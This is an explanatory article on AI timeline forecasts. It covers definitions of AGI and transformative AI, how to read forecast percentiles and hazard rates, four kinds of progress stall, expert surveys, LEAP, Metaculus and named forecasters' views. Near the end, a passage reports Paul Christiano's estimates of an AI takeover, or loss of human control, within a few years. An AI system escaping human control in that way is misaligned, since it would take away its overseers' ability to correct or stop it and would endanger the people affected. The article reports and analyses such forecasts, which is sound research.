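# Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and the chance of a stall first

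## What a timeline forecast says

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a certain level of ability or effect on the world. Computer scientists have published such forecasts since at least the 1980s, and over the past five years most forecasters have moved their dates earlier. The dates still differ widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to make the human researchers at AI companies dispensable during 2027. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a survey in which AI researchers' combined forecast does not reach a 50% chance of all human occupations being automated until the next century. Some forecasters who lean towards early dates also think progress may slow or stop for a while first. Such a stall could delay arrival by years or decades, depending on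 its cause.

To compare two forecast dates, a reader needs to know which event each forecaster means and how much probability each places before and after the headline year.

### The event

Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016). He defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (2019) that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it. Later writers have tried to define the term more concretely. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the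 rate of scientific and technological progress.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but there is no agreement on how much of that work it must cover or which humans it must match. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that OpenAI's charter sets the bar at "most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, and in February 2026 he thought it might come after 2030, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*. That September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same after the release of the company's model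 GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither of them gave a definition. A date for AGI is hard to interpret without one, because AGI could already have arrived by one person's standard and still be years away by another's.

Surveys need tighter wording, and even that does not always help. In autumn 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

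The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect a framing effect. The people who answered about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have shifted their expectations. Some may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment. The label HLMI is also easy to misread, because an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that do most jobs as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar.

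The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has largely replaced the term AGI in its forecasts with narrower milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the three most important milestones by the work AI would take over at each one.

An Automated Coder can replace the whole coding staff of a company that is trying to build AGI. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also match the best human researcher's judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. Lifland and colleagues write that a company would then do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team in the world and no AI.

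Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human specialists at almost every kind of cognitive work. To pass AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI, a system placed in the present day, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It only needs to be able to automate any tenth of those jobs at a time, using half of the country's AI computing power.

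All three milestones describe what a system can do, perhaps only inside the company that built it, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability first existing, its use in widespread products, and its measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between these stages can be long, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show the productivity gains from electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old lags may not apply to software.

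### Reading the distribution

A forecaster who is unsure of the date can divide 100% of probability among the years ahead and "never". The mode is the most likely year, where the resulting curve peaks. A percentile is the date by which a given share of the probability has built up, so a forecaster whose 10th percentile is 2027 sees a 10% chance of arrival by then. The 50th percentile is the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contains 80% of the probability, and Ord treats it in his Forethought essay as a decent guide to the dates a person finds credible.

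Ord examines a curve for TED-AI that Kokotajlo published in January 2026. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The curve has a short, steep slope on the left and a long tail on the right, because the event cannot happen in the past but could happen at almost any time in the next several decades. The tail pulls the median to 2030, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives it as December of that year. The 80% range runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a one-in-five chance that the true date lies outside it. The far tail is probably the least firm part of the forecast. On 30 December 2025 Kokotajlo gave only a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, whereas the January curve, as Ord reads it, leaves more than 10%.

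Any single number taken from this curve will mislead some readers. Those who see only the mode may think Kokotajlo expects arrival by 2028, when he thinks it 73% likely to come later or not at all. Ord suspects that most people who are told the median is "four years from now" will hear "between three and five years". He shows the spread by dividing the same probability by American presidential terms: 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Only about a third of the probability falls in the term that contains the median.

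These figures also yield another quantity, the yearly chance of arrival, which statisticians call the hazard rate. This is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before:

yearly chance = (probability on that year) ÷ (1 − probability on all earlier years)

The same formula works for presidential terms. The chance for the current term is 28%. If that term passes without TED-AI, 72% of the original probability is left, and the chance for the next term is 35 ÷ 72, or about 49%. If that one passes too, 37% is left, and the chance for the following term is 13 ÷ 37, or about 35%. Spread evenly within each term, the chance is a little over 10% a year until January 2029, about 15% a year for the next four years, and about 10% a year for the four after that. On this curve, if TED-AI has not arrived by the early 2030s, those are the most dangerous years to be unprepared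 for, even though the peak is in 2028. The later fall in the yearly chance makes sense, because if the early 2030s pass without arrival, the problem was probably harder than it looked, or something has got in the way.

Confusing a forecast's mode with its median has already led to misleading news reports. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might surpass humans in 2027. That was the group's modal year, and they later added a note saying that their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now due in 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that newspapers had compared an old mode with the output of a new model run at its median settings, and had mistaken the displayed settings, which were Lifland's,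 for Kokotajlo's. The group's timelines had lengthened, however. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The size of the reported delay was therefore about right, but the stories wrongly suggested that the group had once been confident of 2027.

The January curve is a useful example, but its author no longer believes it. The AI Futures Project reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI had moved about a year and a half earlier. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Forecasts changed so much that year that one without its date of issue is close to useless.

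When forecast curves are broad, differences between their medians also make disagreements look larger than they are. Ord reproduces 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo and two other researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, of when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the curves had the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a good deal. Ord, whose own median for transformative AI is 2038, thinks averaging the three forecasts is a reasonable approach.

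Two such forecasters may differ little, even if their medians are a decade apart. Suppose one gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and the other gives 20%. Arrival by then would favor the first forecast by a factor of 2.5 (50 ÷ 20), and if it doesn't arrive, that would favor the second by a factor of 1.6 (80 ÷ 50). Neither result would be strong evidence against either forecast, and both people should have been telling governments all along that arrival within five years was a serious possibility. Even so, Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who look at the same data and agree on the definition still reach very different conclusions.

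### How language models are trained

The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, and people who argue about whether they will keep improving use a few terms for how companies build them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next fragment. Predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge and some ability to reason, which the model acquires along the way.

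In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software, and a person or an automatic check scores each attempt. The developer adjusts the model so that it does more of what scored well. Brockman explained in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) that better pretraining speeds up this stage because the model makes fewer mistakes when it tries things out.

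Compute is the amount of calculation used in developing and running AI. Companies buy chips and electricity to get it, and divide it between training models, running experiments and serving customers. Better algorithms produce better results from the same amount of compute, so forecasters also use the term effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from those algorithms.

Companies began to scale up reinforcement learning sharply in 2024. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought this very plausibly explained the faster progress since 2024, and he expected the boost to weaken. Once reinforcement learning uses most of the training compute, the compute spent on it can grow no faster than the total.

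### Four kinds of stall

A stall is a marked slowing of AI progress, or a halt. Kokotajlo forecasts early dates for transformative AI, but he also wrote in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post that a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. These views are consistent as long as one is clear about what has slowed down and why, because people call at least four different situations a slowdown.

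Compute, skilled staff and data have all been growing fast, but the AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that this growth will slow in the near future as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. In that case the method would still work, but each improvement would take longer to achieve. Progress could speed up again as soon as new funding or power stations arrived.

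Language models may also level off short of general ability, however much compute goes into them. Kokotajlo is scornful of most claims of this sort, having seen one supposed limit after another overcome, but he finds two possible limits plausible. One is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. The other is data efficiency, or how much a system can learn from few examples. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in an October 2025 lecture, covered by R&D World, arguing that the returns from more data and compute had already begun to diminish. Events in 2026 suggest otherwise. Lifland and colleagues report that the independent evaluator METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. If language models do reach a limit later, though, more money alone will not overcome it. Progress would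 then depend on a new method, as different from language models as they were from what came before, and no one can predict when that will be found.

Companies or governments may also slow development on purpose, a possibility that many published forecasts deliberately exclude. Lifland and colleagues give their dates on the assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown", in a post that goes on to call for one. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. These forecasts estimate how soon AI would arrive if development went ahead unimpeded. To get the actual chance of arrival by a given date, a reader has to lower the forecast probability according to how likely a pause seems. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) that timelines lengthen if the laboratories or governments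 agree to limit the pace.

In the remaining case, commentators and investors lose faith in AI while the models keep improving at the measured rate or faster. Something like this happened around the turn of 2026. Newspapers were reporting that the AI 2027 group had pushed back its dates, and Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, retells how the podcaster Rob Wiblin decided that AI was in a slump and then publicly retracted the claim. Twyman's account is second-hand. Better evidence comes from the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, which reported that over the previous three to five months AI had improved at programming tasks faster than the group had expected.

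A stall of opinion can turn into another kind of stall. Sarma and colleagues list the conditions that could bring on another "AI winter", the field's name for its past periods of slow research: a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, a public backlash, and regulation. A backlash makes regulation easier to pass. Nervous lenders can stop funding data centres while AI models are still improving.

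## Surveys, expert panels and crowd forecasts

A single forecaster may be well informed or may just hold unusual views, so researchers also pool the answers of many people. The most cited examples are a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of an expert panel, and the crowd forecasts on the website Metaculus. Their median dates for AGI, or something like it, range from 2032 to 2116. Much of that range comes from differences in who took part and how the organisers worded the question.

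### The 2023 survey of AI authors

Grace and colleagues ran their survey in October 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. The median forecasts were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labour, but the early percentiles matter more for anyone planning for the next few years. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) puts the 20% point on the same curve at 2031. Full automation of labour had a 10% chance by 2037.

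The HLMI median was 2060 in the previous survey, in the summer of 2022, so it moved 13 years closer in about 14 months. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved by only one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes another survey, from late 2019, that also found a median of 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. Its organisers also re-surveyed a small group who had answered in 2016. The group's date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size could have been chance.

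ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and it probably explains much of the change. The 2023 survey also drew on six venues instead of two, but people who had published at the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider sample is not the reason. If one year of visible progress can move the median forecast 13 years earlier, researchers' forecasts probably rest on fairly loose impressions, and a survey from 2023 is a poor guide to what the same people think now.

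The most quoted expert median comes from the 2023 round of the survey and is three years old. Grace's *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods mentions a fourth round, run in 2024, with results "coming soon", but in May 2026 that October 2025 post was still the newest on the blog of AI Impacts, the group behind the survey. Early that year, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts.

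### How the wording moves the date

In all three published rounds, including 2023, the median for automating every occupation came more than 60 years after the median for doing every task. Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it, and projected the same pace forward. The typical answer implied 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years people gave when asked directly about tasks and far below the 93 they gave for occupations.

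The inconsistency is plainer when the comparison is with a single occupation. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the median respondent saw a 5% chance of AI being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Yet in the raw answers tabulated by Adamczewski, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of AI doing every task within ten years. For 2043, the figures were 10% for the one job and 30% for every task. AI that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so the chance of the former should never be higher than the chance of the latter. The respondents were inconsistent as a group, though perhaps not as individuals, because different people answered the two questions.

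Each timing question in the survey also came in two versions. Half of the respondents named the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Those who named years reached 50% after 17 years, or 2040, while those who gave probabilities reached it after 34 years, or 2057. Someone with a settled view would give the same curve either way. The published 2047 combines the two results.

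| Years after the 2023 survey | Median answer when asked for the year | Median answer when asked for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | not asked |
| 10 | not asked | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | not asked | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | not asked |

Researchers must also choose how to combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. A minority who give very high probabilities for early years can raise this average. Among people who gave a probability for HLMI within ten years, the average was 18% and the median 10%.

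Adamczewski instead takes the median person's probability for each year, and pools the questions about tasks and occupations. This gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement, and very little that the median is better than the average. The same set of questionnaires has produced 2047, 2073 and 2116, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any of these dates.

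The respondents also disagreed with each other. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. The survey is weak evidence for any particular year, but good evidence that many AI researchers in 2023 took arrival within a decade or two seriously and that many others did not.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

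The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, known as LEAP, is much more recent. Its founding white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting political and economic events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

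This is easier than HLMI in two respects, because HLMI covers physical work and has to be cheaper than people. It is harder in another, because a system that a company keeps to itself does not count. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which is slightly different from the probability that such a system arrives by then. A stubborn or divided panel could delay agreement for years.

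The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. The institute then asked what year it would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. Experts' median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The assumption makes these dates earlier than they would otherwise be, because it removes every future in which AGI comes after 2100, never comes, or fails to convince the panel. To put those futures back, multiply by the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 at all:

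chance by a given year = (chance before 2100) × (chance by that year, if before 2100)

For the experts this gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is the year when the total reaches 50%, which requires a conditional figure of 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625). A straight line between the experts' answers for 2050 and 2065 puts that year at about 2057. This is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" is about seven years too early, and the institute's own heading for the result can be read that way. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047.

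These numbers imply a low yearly chance of arrival. The panel's 20% chance by 2039 works out to less than 2% a year. If it were spread evenly over those years, the chance of arrival before 2031 would be about 7%. From 2039 to 2065, the yearly chance rises to between 2.5% and 3%. Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve for TED-AI, a broadly similar milestone, put the yearly chance between 10% and 15% for most of the next decade.

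The panel's forecast already includes the chance of a stall. The LEAP question, as the institute reports it, does not tell people to assume that science continues without disruption, as the HLMI question does. A panellist who expected governments to halt development for ten years should therefore have given a later date. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the survey wave leaves out the answers.

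Another question in the same wave comes closer to transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it. The institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9, and level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total of 35% for an effect at least as large as agriculture's. Superforecasters' answers for the two levels add up to almost 32%.

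Both figures are well above the experts' 20% for AGI by 2039. Averages tend to be higher than medians when a minority gives high probabilities, which may explain some of the difference. Some panellists may also think that AI could remake society without meeting the strict test for AGI.

Superforecasters raised their forecasts more than experts did between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the Richter question both times, superforecasters' average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

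The panel's best-known early result is the 23% that its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, gave for "rapid progress" by the end of 2030, a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that respondents had predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, but the institute had reported that share as a probability. Someone who was sure the rapid scenario would not happen would still have answered 23% if they expected 23% of panellists to choose it. The institute later corrected its wording. The AGI question in wave eight avoids this mistake because respondents give the probability of a definite event, but that event is still a vote by the panel.

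Wave nine ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered the risks of AI. It gave no new date for AGI, but one result is relevant to a deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting a first release because both models had already been released. A blocked release would not necessarily slow research inside the company, but experts think governments may intervene long before the experts' median date for AGI.

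### Metaculus and the betting markets

Anyone can submit forecasts to Metaculus, which combines them into a running estimate. Its main AGI question asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains the four conditions a system has to meet to qualify. The system must pass as human in conversation with a person who is trying to expose it as a machine. It must show expertise in many subjects, pass difficult tests of reasoning, and control a robot well enough to do assembly work from a demonstration or written instructions. A single system must do all of this and be able to explain what it is doing.

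80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 the crowd gave a 25% chance of such a system by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. A copy of the Metaculus page from April shows a median forecast of August 2032 from about 1,800 forecasters.

In 2020 the median was still around 50 years away, and most of the fall since then came early. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the date had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. Grace and colleagues cite another 2023 reading, of 2039, so the estimate was swinging widely. In 2026 the median was still in the early 2030s. It had slipped by about two years over the year to February 2026, around the time newspapers were reporting longer timelines elsewhere.

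80,000 Hours thinks the Metaculus test is too hard in one way and too easy in another. The test requires robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system could automate most office work and still fail. But it doesn't require a system to pursue a long project or come up with a new scientific idea, so a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs. The crowd's date may therefore refer to something well short of transformative AI.

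In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in January 2026, traders on Kalshi put the chance of OpenAI reaching AGI by 2030 at 40%. Around the same time, traders on Polymarket put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9%.

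These prices deserve little weight. They are almost a year old, and TechBullion, which misstates the median of the Grace survey, does not give the rules of either contract. Brockman's remarks in September 2026, for example, might have counted under a contract that paid out when a company announced AGI, but would have been irrelevant under one that required an independent test. Betting on a distant date also ties up money for years, which can distort the price.

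### Who answers, and why panels give later dates

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it and to answer surveys about it. This was a problem for the older poll by Müller and Bostrom, whose median for a weaker kind of HLMI was 2040. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the poll's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 from a list of the field's 100 most cited authors. The conference-goers were also the most likely to reply, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that the AGI groups gave the earliest dates.

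Grace and colleagues took more trouble over this, contacting every author they could find, keeping the invitation vague about the subject, and paying people to take part. Even so, only 15% responded, which is fairly normal for a survey of this size but leaves room for bias. The known differences in response rates suggest the published date is, if anything, slightly late, because people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI sooner than other respondents.

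Enthusiasts did not dominate the survey either, as only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. That is reassuring about bias but less so about the quality of the forecasts. Most of the dates must have come from people who had never given the subject much thought, and publishing papers on one kind of algorithm does little to prepare someone to predict the whole field.

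Metaculus forecasts may skew early because of who takes part. 80,000 Hours suspects that the site's forecasters are unusually interested in AI, and other groups that volunteer forecasts also give early dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who had entered the previous year's forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task.

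Definitions explain some of the gap between the LEAP and Metaculus dates, but probably not most of it. The Metaculus test requires a capable robot, while LEAP's leaves out physical work. That difference alone should make the Metaculus date later, yet it is about 25 years earlier. LEAP's definition also sets a demanding standard for office work and requires persuading a majority of the panel, both of which push its date later. Even so, a large part of the gap must come from differences between the forecasters. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, who may give more weight to how slowly past technologies spread, while many Metaculus forecasters follow each new model closely.

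Superforecasters used to be the clearest example of a cautious panel. In 2022, a group of 33 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. The superforecasters on LEAP now give about 40% by 2047, and their median is earlier than the experts'. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because both the people and the definition are different. But much of the earlier caution seems to be due to when the survey was done, before ChatGPT and before many of the superforecasters had reason to follow AI closely.

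None of this shows that specialists are right and panels wrong. Specialists, especially those who run AI companies, know the most about unreleased models, but they also have money and reputations at stake. Short-term results do not settle the matter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found little difference between people with early and late timelines.

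80,000 Hours concludes from the disagreement that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030. It compares this to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. The other 70% may well be right, but nobody would treat the lack of consensus as a reason to ignore the danger. The argument applies to early AGI as long as those who expect it are a reasonably large and well-informed minority, which they are, judging by these surveys.

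The table below lists the pooled forecasts by event and date. The LEAP probabilities include the chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100.

| Forecasters | Date asked | Event | Early probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| AI authors (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Full automation of labour: every occupation | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |
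| The same survey, reanalysed (Adamczewski) | October 2023 | Tasks and occupations pooled | 20% by 2048 | 2073 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 20% by 2039 | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 without that condition |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 40% by 2047 | 2047 if before 2100 |
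| Metaculus crowd (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | Four-part test, including robotics | 25% by 2029 | 2033 |
| Metaculus crowd (Metaculus) | April 2026 | Four-part test, including robotics | not given | August 2032 |
| Kalshi traders (TechBullion) | January 2026 | OpenAI reaches AGI; rules not given | 40% by 2030 | none |
| Polymarket traders (TechBullion) | Early 2026 | AGI; rules not given | 9% by 2027 | none |

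## What named forecasters expect and why

Unlike a survey median, an individual forecast usually comes with reasons, which readers can check against later events. Most of the forecasters below moved their dates earlier during 2026, but their forecasts still range from next year to the middle of the century.

### Forecasts for the next few years

Paul Christiano has changed his forecast more than most forecasters have. He co-invented the technique of training language models on human ratings, ran safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In 2023 his timelines were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called "relatively modest" in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. In March 2026 Christiano wrote that AI was around the 90th percentile of the timelines he had held in 2019 and 2021,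 apparently meaning that progress had been near the fast end of what he thought likely. He added that arrival in one to four years would be consistent with existing trends. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, quotes the statement and agrees with it.

By November Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, if developers do not slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes his two reasons: how well AI now does at research in mathematics and computer science, and data from Anthropic and METR consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the previous six to twelve months. Christiano thinks the surge in mathematics could repeat in machine learning, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member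 says* (2026). Machine learning is messier and needs more compute, but companies are putting far more effort into automating it. He accepts that the current pace cannot last indefinitely, but sees no evidence that a slowdown will come in the next four years.

The press mostly covered a different forecast. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and roughly even odds of one if companies built AI as fast as they could. This forecast depends on whether people keep control of AI as well as on when powerful AI arrives. The two forecasts are reasonably consistent. Multiplying a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year by a one-in-two chance of losing control of it gives about 17%, and Christiano puts the one-year risk "significantly" above 10% if companies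 move at full speed. He also warned that any such number is a subjective opinion, and his own have changed quickly. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a higher probability to a much easier event, the arrival of "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, to take another three to six years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and in mid-September 2026 he was still comfortable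 with that figure, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In late November he raised it to a provisional 65% before 2028. Inc. Russia links the timing to a run of scientific results that included the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

To pass his proposed test, a system must succeed at every typical human task, and teams with full access to it must then search for months without finding a weak point. If minimal AGI arrives late in 2027, nobody could confirm it by this test until 2028.

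Demis Hassabis, who runs the same company, has moved his date further, and he uses a stricter standard for AGI, a system with every human cognitive ability. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). In January 2026 he thought AGI was five to ten years away. By mid-year he said 2030, give or take a year, and in October he said two to three years. The midpoint of his range moved from about 2033 to 2029 in nine months. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of the change to progress with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved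 problems.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said it would almost certainly come by 2030. In February 2026 he still expected it within a few years, but his most confident forecast had moved later, to a 90% chance within ten years. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises his reasoning. Amodei has believed since 2017 that more compute, more and better data and longer training reliably produce more capable systems. His main doubt is about work that is hard to check, though he thinks models already generalise to some of it.

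Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI capable of fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). Patel, who had been among the better-known doubters, now expects faster progress. His earlier median was 2032 for AI that learns a white-collar job as easily as a person does. In November 2026 he predicted a harder achievement at an earlier date, with AI matching the best human experts in every field by 2030, as quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* (2026).

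### Forecasts centred on the early 2030s

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, is best known for a 2020 report that estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. Its median forecast for transformative AI was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). She now expects AI to take over much of AI research around 2030, and has carefully defined what that would mean.

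On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that when a forecast is only a few years long, changing the definition of the milestone can double or triple its length. She therefore defines three milestones by what would happen if all the humans in a field stopped working. AI is "adequate" when work would continue, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed things up. Computer chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing. In farming, removing the people would still stop all production, even though tractors do most of the heavy work.

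Cotra thinks AI research could reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Her median date for parity is early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 across the whole chain of chip factories, power stations and mines that AI depends on.

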